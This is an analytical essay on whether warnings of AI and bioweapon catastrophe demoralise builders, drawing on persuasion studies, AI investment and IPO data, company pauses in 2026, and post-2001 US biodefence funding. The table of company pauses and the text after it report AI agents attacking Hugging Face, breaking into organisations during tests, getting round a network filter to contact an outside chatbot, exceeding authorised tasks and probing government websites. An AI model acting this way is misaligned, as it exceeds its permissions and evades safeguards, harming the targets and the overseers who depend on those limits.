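The trial also included a message about efficacy, which described how people had solved global problems together, such as the hole in the ozone layer. It raised support for climate policies but did not increase tree planting, so a belief that action works was not enough to make people complete the task either. No group received both the doom message and the efficacy message, which is the combination Witte's model is about.

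The doom message backfired among people who began with low or moderate belief in climate change, reducing their support for climate policies. Average belief was about 86 out of 100, so there were few such people and the effect disappears in the overall average. This looks like the fear control in Witte's model, in which people reject a threat they would rather not face. An investor who already doubts that AI is dangerous might doubt it more after a grimmer warning, and leave his investments where they were.

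In a linked study, behavioural scientists predicted how the messages would affect American participants. They predicted the effects on beliefs and policy support better than the general public did, but for tree planting their predictions were no better than assuming the messages would have no effect. This is a reason to doubt confident claims that talk of doom either increases or reduces effort.

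### People who expect the end, and a film that showed it

Pinker cites a 2013 survey by Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley of about 2,000 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”* reproduces the statement he cites, that with such a bleak future people should concentrate on themselves and their loved ones. About half of respondents agreed with it. But almost 80% agreed with another statement, that we need to transform our worldview and way of life to create a better future for the world.

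Those shares add up to about 130%, so at least three in ten people must have agreed with both statements. A woman who expects hard times may, without contradiction, look after her family and also campaign for change. Pinker's figure is accurate, but it doesn't show that people who expect a collapse have given up, because many of them may want to do something about it. Nor does the larger figure show that anyone acted, since people can agree with a statement about transforming the world without doing anything to change it.

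Pinker and his critic Émile Torres both endorse what the economist Paul Romer calls conditional optimism, which is roughly the belief that things will go well if people do the necessary work. In Witte's terms, a conditional optimist rates efficacy as high and can also rate the threat as high.

*The Day After*, a 1983 American television film about a nuclear war, is the best-known attempt to frighten a whole country with a catastrophe. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) counts it among the films that mobilised the public, and cites a 1989 study by Schofield and Pavelchak of its effect on attitudes to nuclear war. A rise in public concern is some evidence against the view that frightening films leave people feeling helpless. It is weaker evidence that people act, and a study of television viewers can't show whether any physicists changed jobs because of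 the film.

The film's success counts against Trippenbach and colleagues' argument that human extinction is a poor subject for a public campaign. They reply that nuclear war was already concrete to people in 1983. Pupils had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and millions of people remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If they are right, warnings about engineered pandemics should be easier to take in than warnings about superintelligence, since nearly everyone remembers Covid.

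### Warnings about AI

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans to find out which messages about AI would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Respondents saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling, and did this 15 times.

Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk came last. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, a broader theme than bioweapons, had modest appeal, mainly to the oldest respondents and to people who had voted for Donald Trump. Among people aged 18 to 24, existential risk ranked fourth out of six.

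A ranking can't show that a message discourages anyone, because one theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had made people more eager to act. The respondents were also judging messages, and nobody checked whether they signed anything afterwards. Two of the paper's four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand AI regulation, so the test was designed to help choose a campaign.

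The paper partly explains why existential risk did poorly with terror management theory, which holds that people defend themselves against reminders of death. It acknowledges having no direct evidence of this for AI. The health experiments also count against the theory. The message used the word "death" in 89 of the 248 samples, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no support for any of the three predictions they drew from the theory. The paper's simpler explanation, that extinction by AI is unlike anything people have experienced, seems more likely.

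Its claim that three years of warnings had failed to mobilise the public also predates September 2026, when Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic brought the same warning to the whole country.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a different worry, that fear of extinction takes attention from other problems. Pinker thinks it does, as do many critics of AI companies, who have in mind harms such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, and varied how they portrayed the risks of AI.

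Stories about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which they still ranked higher. In a University of Zurich announcement, Gilardi concluded that public discussion "shouldn’t be 'either-or'". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* points out that Hoes calls existential risk "sci-fi doom" when describing the result. Any bias she had was probably against the people her finding helps.

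The experiments weaken one of Pinker's three objections to doom-mongering, at least as it applies to individuals. They don't rule out an effect on institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the finding leaves open whether stories of catastrophe affect funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. A foundation may worry about two problems as easily as one, but the money it grants to one is no longer available for the other.

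Hoes and Gilardi measured participants' concern but not whether they felt hopeless. Neither they nor Trippenbach and colleagues gave participants anything to build.

### Whether builders react like the public

Nearly all of these experiments used members of the public or students and asked them for an opinion, a promise or a few minutes of work. None followed people deciding whether to found a company, join a vaccine laboratory or leave an AI developer. No published trial appears to have tested how warnings affect the morale or career choices of AI engineers or safety researchers.

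Builders may well differ from the public. They know more about the technology, which might make them better at spotting exaggeration or more frightened by a warning that is true. They also have more efficacy, since an engineer who designs air filters can respond to a warning about engineered viruses by designing a better one, while an office worker can do very little. On Witte's model, the same warning should therefore be more likely to move the engineer to act. But a founder risks years of her life rather than a few minutes, so even a small loss of hope could matter more.

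Trippenbach and colleagues note that early warnings moved members of the AI safety community to act, and suggest that these people are unusually able to think about mortal danger and remain effective. That may be true, but the community consists of people who stayed, so studying it misses anyone who read the same warnings, despaired and went into other work. Torres's own story of being drawn into the field by fear has the same limitation.

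The community had its own argument about morale in 2022. On 1 April, Eliezer Yudkowsky published a post on the forum LessWrong announcing that his institute had adopted a new strategy, "death with dignity". He wrote that humanity would not solve the problem of making superintelligent AI safe, and that people should try to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. Because of the date and some evasive answers at the end about whether he was joking, readers could not be sure how literally to take the announcement, though few doubted that his pessimism was real.

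The post was less fatalistic than its title. Yudkowsky proposed measuring dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. By that measure, a project that raised the chance of survival from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 would earn about as much dignity as one that raised it from 1% to 2%, although the second adds a hundred times as much to that chance. In terms of Witte's model, he told readers that the threat was almost certain but offered them a kind of success they could still achieve.

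Jeffrey Ladish, who also worked on AI risk, replied within days in a post called "Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs". In card games, an out is a card that would still win a losing hand, and a player who is behind should play as if that card will come. In practice this is much the same advice as Yudkowsky's, since both men wanted people to work on whatever would help in the worlds where survival is possible. They disagreed about which description would keep people working, a psychological question that neither of them tested. The comments under the posts aren't enough to settle it, because people who gave up on the subject had little reason to stay and comment.

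An organisation that trains people for careers in AI safety or biosecurity could test the effect of frightening messages by giving half of each class a grim forecast and the other half a milder one, teaching both the same skills, and checking two years later who was working on defences. If 20% of graduates normally go into such work and the grim forecast cuts this to 16%, the organisation would need about 2,900 students to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also have to be willing to discourage some of them from doing this work.

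## What investors, staff and AI companies did as warnings grew

Nobody seems to have run such a trial, but records exist of many decisions people in the AI industry made about their money and careers as the warnings grew. The first of two main waves of warning came in spring 2023, when researchers and executives called for a moratorium on more powerful AI. The second came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and, within days, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. If warnings discourage builders on a large scale, investment or staffing should have suffered after at least one wave.

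### Spending by the largest companies

Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google's owner, Alphabet, build many of the data centres that AI runs on. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) counts more than $210 billion of capital spending by the four companies in the third quarter of 2026. That was 84% of what they spent in all of 2024, which implies a 2024 total of about $250 billion. The Financial Times put their 2025 spending at about $410 billion. In October 2026 the companies expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion that year, nearly three times the 2024 total.

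Other counts differ only slightly. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* cites a Financial Times figure of $207 billion for the third quarter, up from $113 billion a year earlier. The Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* puts investment in the first nine months of 2026 at $496.7 billion, 93% more than in the same months of 2025.

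Fitzgerald also records what each company said during the year about its plans for 2026, shown here in billions of dollars:

| Date of plan | Amazon | Google | Meta | Microsoft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 200 | 175–185 | 115–135 | over 140 (estimate) | over 640 |
| July | 220 | 195–205 | 130–145 | 175 | 720–745 |
| October | 220 | 195–205 | 135–145 | 170 | 720–740 |

The companies' figures hardly changed between July, before the September warnings, and October, after them. Only Microsoft cut its plan, by $5 billion, and it blamed other firms for delivering data-centre capacity late.

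Three months may be too short to see an effect, though. Companies order chips and sign leases years ahead, so an executive discouraged by the September warnings could not have cancelled much by October. Any effect might not show until 2027 or 2028.

A rising total also cannot show how much the companies would have invested without the warnings. Suppose the four companies spend $730 billion in 2026 but would have spent $800 billion if nobody had warned of catastrophe. The warnings would then have reduced investment by $70 billion, even though spending rose by almost 80% from the year before. If the companies would otherwise have spent only $650 billion, the warnings added $80 billion, as people who think that warnings sell AI would expect. The spending records are consistent with both possibilities, but they do rule out discouragement strong enough to outweigh every reason to spend more.

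### Start-ups in late 2025

Start-ups should be more sensitive than Amazon to investors' moods, because most of them must raise new money every year or two. Jensen Huang complained in January 2026 that pessimists were scaring investors away, which implied that start-ups had recently found it harder to raise money than they otherwise would have.

Funding data for 2025 show no sign that warnings discouraged investment in AI. tianpan.co's *AI Captured 50% of All Global VC Funding in 2025* cites Crunchbase data that put venture investment in AI companies at $202 billion, 75% more than in 2024. Fox Business' *AI leaders argue software will adapt* cites a Forbes estimate that start-ups raised more than $340 billion and that over 65% of it, or at least $221 billion, went to AI companies.

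AI companies received half of the money invested in software start-ups in 2025, according to *AI Buzzwords in Your Pitch Deck Will Not Cut It* (Walker, 2026). The figures come from Carta, a company that start-ups use to track who owns their shares. AI companies' portion was still 48% without the giant late-stage deals, which could have hidden a shortage of money for other AI companies.

These are annual figures, so they could hide a dip in the last months of 2025, but any dip was brief. Investors put $300 billion into start-ups of all kinds in the first quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as in the previous quarter, according to *Four AI giants just raised $188 billion* (Fritjofsson and Sellers, 2026). Excluding the $188 billion raised by the four AI giants, the total was about $112 billion, slightly more than the 2025 quarterly average from the same source, which includes that year's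 giant deals.

Finance.ua's *Чого найбільше бояться інвестори, які вклалися в штучний інтелект* relays interviews from the news site Quartz in which investors described their worries about their own AI investments. They talked about a bubble, start-ups with nearly identical products, and the industry's dependence on chips from Taiwan. None of them mentioned AI killing everyone. Guru Chahal, a partner at Lightspeed Venture Partners, which had raised $9 billion that December, mentioned a new pandemic, but as something that could interrupt data centre construction.

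Warnings may well have discouraged some investors Huang knows. But if they had discouraged many, AI companies' share of investment would probably have fallen, and it's hard to find any period when it did.

### Share prices in September 2026

Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation on X in the second week of September. He wrote that the industry would soon have "superhuman systems that can hack anything". He began giving interviews the same day and was national news by 10 September. Chip makers' shares rose on Friday the 11th, according to Mint's *US market crash*, so the resignation by itself did not start a sharp sell-off.

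Amodei published his essay on Saturday. Reuters' *Nasdaq drags on Wall St as AI slowdown fears hammer Nvidia, chipmakers* (2026) reported that on Monday Nvidia was down 3.2% in early trading and the main index of American chip companies was down about 6%.

Some shares connected with AI gained, however. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* that Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta each rose by 1% to 2%, and several software companies by more than 3%. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told her this made sense because if AI progress slows, the companies that buy chips can stop expanding and collect profits from the data centres they already own, while chip sellers lose their customers.

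Selling Nvidia and buying Meta makes sense for an investor who expects companies or governments to limit the building of larger models, but someone who thought AI was about to kill everyone would have little reason to do it. In the terms used earlier, investors expected prohibition or obstruction, and the trades had little to do with their own morale. Some welcomed a slower pace. Billy Leung, an investment strategist in Sydney, said in *Anthropic's AI warning may weigh on chip stocks, but trade seen intact* (Burgess, Hsu and Yokoyama, 2026) that it would give companies time to make money from what they had already built.

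It's also unclear how much of the fall the essay caused. Oil had passed $108 a barrel that day, and traders saw an 89% chance that the US Federal Reserve would raise interest rates within the week. Chip shares had already lost 14% since June. Luria doubted that any slowdown was under way, because no laboratory had announced a halt to training.

The fall did not last. The Nasdaq, an American share index with many technology companies, ended that week 0.7% higher and closed at a record the following Monday (The Brussels Times' *Nasdaq surges to a new record as AI stocks drive Wall Street*). On 5 October it set another record, as did Nvidia, then worth $5.76 trillion (The Straits Times' *Nasdaq notches record high close as investors focus on earnings*). Investors also kept funding AI companies privately. The Chinese developer Z.AI raised $5 billion over the same weekend that Amodei asked the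 industry to slow down.

A longer market fall began in October, and analysts attributed most of it to financial causes. The Straits Times' *Nasdaq climbs as US chip and AI-linked stocks bounce back* (2026) cited higher interest rates and the cost of AI. On 22 October the chip index fell 6.7%, and by the end of the month the Nasdaq's 100 largest companies were roughly 10% below their peak, according to AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026). Alphabet, Meta and Amazon together went from bringing in $36.4 billion more than they spent in the third quarter of 2025 to spending $45.2 billion more than they brought in a year later. In *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage* (2026), Cahn, an early-stage investor, thinks the market fell because investors had realised that spending on this scale could not continue, although he considers the technology better than ever.

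Fear about safety probably contributed to investors' unease about AI companies. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others* (2026) listed it among the concerns weighing on those companies, along with competition from freely available models. But when data-centre companies postponed their share sales that autumn, Reuters attributed the delays mainly to rising interest rates and doubts about future demand.

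### Anthropic's share sale

In November Anthropic offered shares to the public, though its chief executive says the company works on one of the most dangerous technologies in history. If warnings frighten investors, this one should have frightened the people who were offered those shares.

Some potential investors in Anthropic hesitated, but they did not cite the risk that its product might end civilisation. Reuters' *AI backlash could threaten Anthropic IPO timing, potential investors say* (2026) reported on 6 November that some doubted the IPO would go ahead that month. They wanted a lower price because of the company's run of quarterly losses and the huge sums it had promised suppliers, and they were waiting to see whether its revenue growth had recovered.

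The sale went ahead on 18 November at $83 a share, above the planned range of $70 to $78. Anthropic and some existing shareholders sold about 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. Trading opened the next day at $111.50 (CBS News (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The price fell to just over $97 by the close, 17% above the offer price, on a day when the main American indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

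A gain of 17% is close to the usual first-day rise for a new listing. Jay Ritter, who studies share sales at the University of Florida, has found that newly listed American shares have risen by nearly a fifth on average on their first day since 1980, because banks tend to set the price low. The offer valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion with all employee shares included, down from the $2 trillion that people had discussed in early October (The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026)). So investors had cut their valuation of the company by a quarter during a general fall in technology shares, and then bought more shares than it had first planned to sell.

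A group of suppliers and partners invested another $26 billion privately. One of them, Nvidia, invested two months after Huang had said it was irresponsible to scare people about AI.

OpenAI is a better example of concern about catastrophe delaying investment. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, notes that its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a share sale in 2026 because of safety. By Altman's account, the company chose to wait; investors had not refused it money. It now plans to sell shares in 2027. It also sought private money, and according to the Financial Times it cut its target in October from $30 billion to about $20 billion and its valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. The lower valuation was still almost 50% higher than the $852 billion that Reuters reported for March.

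### Why people oppose data centres

The public can also stop builders. In the November elections, voters in many American states backed limits on data centres. Donald Trump Jr told Axios that investors had underestimated the backlash against AI (Stan, 2026, *Trump Jr says investors underestimated the AI backlash*). Investors sold AI shares heavily in the two days after the vote, and on the Thursday more than 50 American technology companies lost at least a tenth of their value. News that day that Microsoft was checking some of its data-centre suppliers more strictly also contributed to the fall. Still, AI shares seem to have fared worse that week than in the week of Amodei's essay.

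If those voters were afraid of human extinction, warnings of catastrophe would deserve much of the credit or blame, but we can't tell from vote totals whether they were. Garfinkle, quoting a colleague, names power-hungry data centres and lost jobs as growing public worries, and suggests that these had made people readier to believe Coxon. If that is right, worry about bills and jobs came first and helped the fear of catastrophe spread.

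A state limit on data centres also fits local complaints better than it fits fear of extinction. A data centre can raise electricity prices or use up land and water where it stands, and a state can prevent that by keeping it out. But this does almost nothing to prevent superintelligence, because the company can build elsewhere. Some people who feared extinction probably voted for the limit anyway, as the only measure on offer. They were unlikely to be the majority, though, given that warnings about jobs and children did best in the survey of AI messages described earlier and warnings about extinction came last.

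None of this is demoralisation. A developer who loses a building permit because her neighbours worry about their electricity bills may be as keen to build as ever, and toning down warnings of extinction would not get her the permit.

### People who left and people who moved

NDTV reported that Coxon left before his shares in Anthropic had vested, so he gave up a job and possibly a good deal of money. Someone who resigns like this leaves one company but may go on working in the field.

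Several of the best-known people to leave AI companies over safety kept working on AI. Jan Leike, who led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had come second to "shiny products", and joined Anthropic within weeks to do similar work. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left the same month and founded Safe Superintelligence, which investors gave $1 billion before it had a product. Daniel Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 at 75, came closer to leaving the field. He has since spent much of his time warning the public, though he had also begun to feel too old for technical work.

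Of these, only Hinton and Coxon stopped building, and Coxon may start again. Leike and Kokotajlo do work that counts as defence building in this dispute, although Leike does it for a company that also makes AI more powerful. Sutskever's company combines defence building with making AI more powerful. Alarm led each of these skilled people to move from one part of the field to another, usually towards safety.

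Resignations over fears of catastrophe attract far more attention than their number deserves. If ten researchers a year left a company of 5,000 for this reason, each departure might make the news, but together they would be 0.2% of the staff. A typical technology company loses a far larger share each year for ordinary reasons.

Stephen McAleese estimates, by listing organisations and their staff, that the number of people working full-time on AI safety grew from about 400 in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025. If the warnings of 2023 had made defence builders give up, one would expect the number to have fallen. His figures are rough, stop before September 2026, and leave out people who considered the work, found the subject hopeless and did something else. Safety work might also have grown anyway as AI improved and donors gave more.

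Marketplace, a public radio programme, met some of the newer recruits to AI safety at a picnic in San Francisco. One of them, Matthew Khoriaty, had turned down a software engineering job at Amazon paying nearly $200,000 and taken a fellowship with Pivotal, an AI safety charity that pays him about a third as much. He said he thought the world was in danger and wanted to help make it safer. Fear led him to work on defences, but he would probably have been building something in either job.

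Two others had reacted differently. Elliot Callender had protested outside OpenAI for more than a month and intended to spend the rest of his life trying to stop AI from killing everyone. Skye Gunasekaran, who studies how AI agents work together, was having second thoughts about doing a doctorate.

Callender explained his outlook by saying that he now steps out in front of moving cars, because he thinks saving ten seconds is worth a one-in-100-million chance of death. His arithmetic is correct if he has little time left. That risk shortens life by an average of 16 seconds for someone with 50 years to live, which is more than the ten saved, but by little more than one second for someone with four years.

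The same reasoning makes long projects look bad. Suppose a researcher believes there is a 10% chance each year that the disaster will arrive. A two-year project then has an 81% chance of being finished in time, but a ten-year project has only a 35% chance. Even if she isn't demoralised, she might drop a doctorate or a new kind of vaccine factory for something quicker. That is sensible if her forecast is right, but if it is wrong, the warnings will have drawn people away from slow defences that society turns out to need. This worry is more specific than general gloom, and perhaps more realistic.

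Only a couple of dozen people came to the picnic, which was advertised as a discussion of calls to slow AI. Everyone Marketplace spoke to felt that time was short and had responded by hurrying. People who had despaired at the same warnings would have had no reason to come.

People who make the warnings also seem to keep working. Mother Jones collected some of the most alarmed statements of November 2026. Kokotajlo said he was "scared, sad, and angry" because he expected AI to begin improving itself explosively in 2027. Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance of a disaster that kills very large numbers of people within six months.

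### Anthropic's promise to pause

Since 2023, AI companies have also published conditions under which they would pause development. Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September of that year. The policy sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on those laboratories use for dangerous germs, with stronger precautions at each higher level. If a model became too dangerous for the precautions Anthropic had ready, the company was to pause until it had adequate ones.

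In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its third level of protection, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon. It added filters for dangerous questions and security against theft of the model. The warning about such weapons led to more work on defences, and Anthropic still put the model on sale.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. According to Semafor and Transformer, it dropped the promise to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Under such a rule, neither of two evenly matched companies would pause, even though a close race is when a pause matters most.

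Anthropic weakened its most important promise only a month after its chief executive, Amodei, stepped up his public warnings with a long essay about the dangers of AI. This is hard to explain if warnings make a company less willing to build, and competition is a much better explanation.

### What made companies stop work

Companies paused some work in 2026. OpenAI described its August pauses in a post called *Path to Astra*, named after its model GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic described its own in a post on 31 August. The Press Trust of India and Reuters reported later pauses.

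| When | What the company stopped | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early August | OpenAI: internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls | OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached its highest level of danger in hacking |
| August | OpenAI: two weeks of training to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned training run until 28 August | OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July |
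| August | Anthropic: hacking tests by outside evaluators, and some riskier training for several weeks | Claude models had broken into three organisations during badly set-up tests |
| Late September | OpenAI: other training and testing of its most capable models with tools | An agent in training had got round a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot |
| Late September | OpenAI: the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks |

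All five pauses followed either something a model had done or a test result about what it could do. The August pauses came before both Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay, so neither can have caused them. The Associated Press gave a different trigger for the late September pause, but it was also an incident, in which agents probed US government websites over the summer.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed. He said the attack on Hugging Face had pushed AI leaders to reconsider the risks, according to Financial Express. Amodei gave the attack as one of his two reasons for wanting a slowdown. The incidents therefore led to some of the warnings as well as the pauses, so anyone who sees both increase could easily mistake one for the cause of the other.

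Earlier warnings may still have mattered. OpenAI set its danger levels for hacking in advance, in a policy it first published in December 2023, after the first wave of warnings. Without such a policy, a worrying test result might have looked like good news about a powerful product. But it's hard to know what OpenAI would have done after its agents attacked another company if nobody had ever written about rogue AI, since most firms would have stopped something after such an attack.

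The companies also stopped some work other than capability building. Anthropic halted outside hacking tests because the tests themselves had become dangerous, and this interrupted work meant to find dangers.

### What has changed since October

The September warnings led to one definite change. Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Anthropic is giving near-employee access to six staff of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Separately, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and reported on 5 November that, judging by test scores, AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years. They thought this was mostly because AI models were helping with the work.

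Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report, so outsiders can't check the figure. A co-founder said the evidence could have helped competitors. METR needs Anthropic's permission to be there, and one of the report's authors received a job offer from the company during the project but declined it. OpenAI later published fuller data on its own research and found only a small increase in speed on a similar measure, as Mother Jones reported. Neither report shows any sign that fear had slowed researchers down.

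Other companies responded mostly with statements. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said Amodei's essay pointed "towards the right path forward", while Amazon did not back an industry-wide slowdown and said it saw no need to choose between progress and safety. Some governments were more willing to act on the warnings. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said that if the people developing the technology were clear that it was time to slow down, Europe should be clear about it too, and she invited the main laboratories to discuss it. President Trump, by contrast, called the concerns a hoax.

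When Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it took to be confident that they were safe, and said the company would not give in to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). This sounds closer to the 2023 promise than to the February 2026 policy, because he attached no condition about competitors. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports that he also spoke of "very real risks" that day.

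Anthropic's spending commitments would make a long pause expensive. It has agreed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and $69.8 billion of that is due within a year. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year, which is slightly less than the amount due. It could still pause for a while, because it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the share sale raised more. Ordinary shareholders couldn't prevent a pause, since the seven founders control 50.1% of the votes. A separate trust elects four of the seven directors, and it is better placed than any investor to hold Amodei to his promise.

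## What fear of bioweapons did to biodefence

The record of how AI companies respond to warnings covers only a few years, but American biodefence has a much longer one. In September 2001, a week after the attacks on New York and Washington, somebody began posting letters containing anthrax spores, and Americans became very afraid of biological weapons. If such fear makes people who build defences give up, money, scientists or research should have become scarcer in the following years.

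### Spending after the anthrax letters

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had nine times as much money for biodefence in the 2002 budget year as in 2001. The table gives yearly figures in millions of dollars. The HHS figures up to 2005 and the totals that include military programmes come from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007). The rest come from Sell and Watson's *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (2013). All the figures leave out Project BioShield, a fund for buying medicines and vaccines, because Congress paid for ten years of it in a few large instalments.

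| Budget year | HHS | All agencies, with military | All agencies, civilian only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 324 | 1,327 | – |
| 2002 | 2,980 | 4,970 | – |
| 2003 | 4,035 | 5,604 | – |
| 2004 | 3,704 | 6,321 | – |
| 2005 | 4,148 | 7,040 | – |
| 2006 | 4,132 | 6,722 | 5,840 |
| 2007 | 4,069 | 6,222 | 5,486 |
| 2008 | 3,993 | – | 5,455 |
| 2009 | 4,360 | – | 6,001 |
| 2010 | 4,068 | – | 5,654 |
| 2011 | 4,150 | – | 5,734 |
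| 2012 | 3,924 | – | 5,560 |
| 2013 (estimate) | 3,986 | – | 5,857 |
| 2014 (request) | 3,850 | – | 6,443 |

American budget years begin in October, so the 2001 figures mostly show what the government was spending before the anthrax letters. Officials and scientists had warned of bioterrorism throughout the 1990s, and *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, notes that preparedness spending was already rising. But the HHS biodefence budget was still only $324 million in 2001. The letters, together with the 11 September attacks, added more than $2.6 billion to it in a year. Other countries had heard the same warnings but had not been attacked with anthrax. According to *Anthrax revisited*, many wealthy countries followed the American example, but with budgets orders of magnitude lower.

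As with Jacob Coxon's resignation in 2026, the spending seems to have required an event as well as a warning. It is good evidence that fear can lead people to fund defences, but much weaker evidence that warnings can do so before anything has happened.

The country then went years without another attack, and attention moved elsewhere, but total spending only levelled off. Civilian biodefence received about as much in 2013 as in 2006, which was worth roughly 13% less after adjusting for consumer prices. Spending probably held up partly because most of it also served other purposes. Of the $6.69 billion requested for 2014, including BioShield, only 12% was for programmes concerned solely with biodefence. Much of the rest was for work such as infectious disease research, which has supporters who aren't worried about terrorism.

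The cuts fell on the people who would respond to an outbreak. Sell and Watson report that the 2014 funding request for state and local preparedness was 30% below the 2002 level, and the request for hospital preparedness was 46% below the 2006 level. *Giants on Clay Feet* describes a "brief surge" in which state and local laboratories bought equipment and hired staff. Laboratories need steady funding to keep those staff, whereas stockpiled vaccines last for some years after people lose interest.

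Fear also led to much more funding for response than for prevention. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, less than 2% of the money since 2001 went to stopping states and terrorists from getting biological weapons. Its 2008 update found that prevention funding had more than doubled since 2007, though from a very low base.

By 2026 there were plenty of warnings about AI and bioweapons, but biodefence funding was falling. Under its *FY 2027 President's Budget Request*, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the part of HHS that manages the national stockpile, would receive $3.3 billion, about 10% less than the year before. In July, ASPR (2026) acknowledged that its stockpile budget had not kept up with the cost of everything the government considers necessary.

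A cheaper defence, screening orders for synthetic DNA, has also stalled. A rule under President Biden would have made federally funded researchers buy only from companies that check orders for dangerous sequences. Trump rescinded the executive order behind the rule and promised a wider one, but his administration missed its own deadline, and in early 2026 Transformer reported that no American law or rule required the checks. Noah Smith and several of his critics favour screening. Nobody involved seems to have despaired of it, but officials had other priorities and the warnings had not changed them.

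### What Project BioShield bought

BioShield addressed a problem also seen in the detector network described earlier, that a product can be worth far more to society than to any one buyer. Drug companies told Congress that they saw little reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on treatments for diseases that hardly anyone gets. So in 2004 Congress set aside $5.6 billion and let HHS promise to buy a product up to ten years before it was ready. A company knew the minimum it would earn if it succeeded, and could receive up to half the money along the way for reaching agreed milestones.

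By 2014 HHS had committed $3.3 billion to 12 products, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act*. The largest purchases against biological threats were these:

| Product | Threat | Doses ordered | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing anthrax vaccine | Anthrax | 29 million | $700 million |
| Vaccine for people who can't safely take the standard one | Smallpox | 24 million | $652 million |
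| Raxibacumab, an antibody treatment | Anthrax | 125,000 | $530 million |
| Antitoxin | Botulism | 200,000 | $476 million |
| Arestvyr, an antiviral | Smallpox | 1.7 million | $433 million |

The anthrax vaccine cost about $24 a dose, and the antibody cost more than $4,000. HHS later decided that about 107,000 doses of botulism antitoxin would be enough, according to CIDRAP's *BioShield report shows growth in biodefense stockpile*.

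The first contract failed. In 2004 HHS agreed to pay VaxGen, a small company, $879 million to deliver 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine within three years. HHS cancelled the contract in 2006 after VaxGen missed a deadline. Despite the fear of bioweapons and a guaranteed buyer, the inexperienced company could not produce the vaccine on time.

Congress took back or moved $2.3 billion of the original fund, but its use of the money suggests it had not lost interest in biodefence. About $1.8 billion went to developing other countermeasures against the same kinds of threat, $304 million to basic research on infectious disease, and $137 million to pandemic flu. Congress cancelled only $25 million outright.

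Even so, the Congressional Research Service wrote in 2014 that the country still lacked treatments or vaccines for many of the threats the government considered most serious, including plague and Ebola. By its twentieth anniversary, the programme had supported an Ebola vaccine and an Ebola treatment (ASPR, 2024). The smallpox vaccine also protects against mpox, a disease that nobody had used as a weapon. Doctors gave it to people at risk in the 2022 outbreak, although most of the stockpiled doses had expired by then.

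### A suspect inside biodefence

The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick. Ivins died in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. A committee of the National Academies later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) says only that they "presumably" came from a federal laboratory.

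In its account of Ivins's motive, the Justice Department suggested that his vaccine programme was failing and pointed out that the attacks rescued it. If that is right, Ivins created the demand for his own product, as Jensen Huang accused cybersecurity companies of doing.

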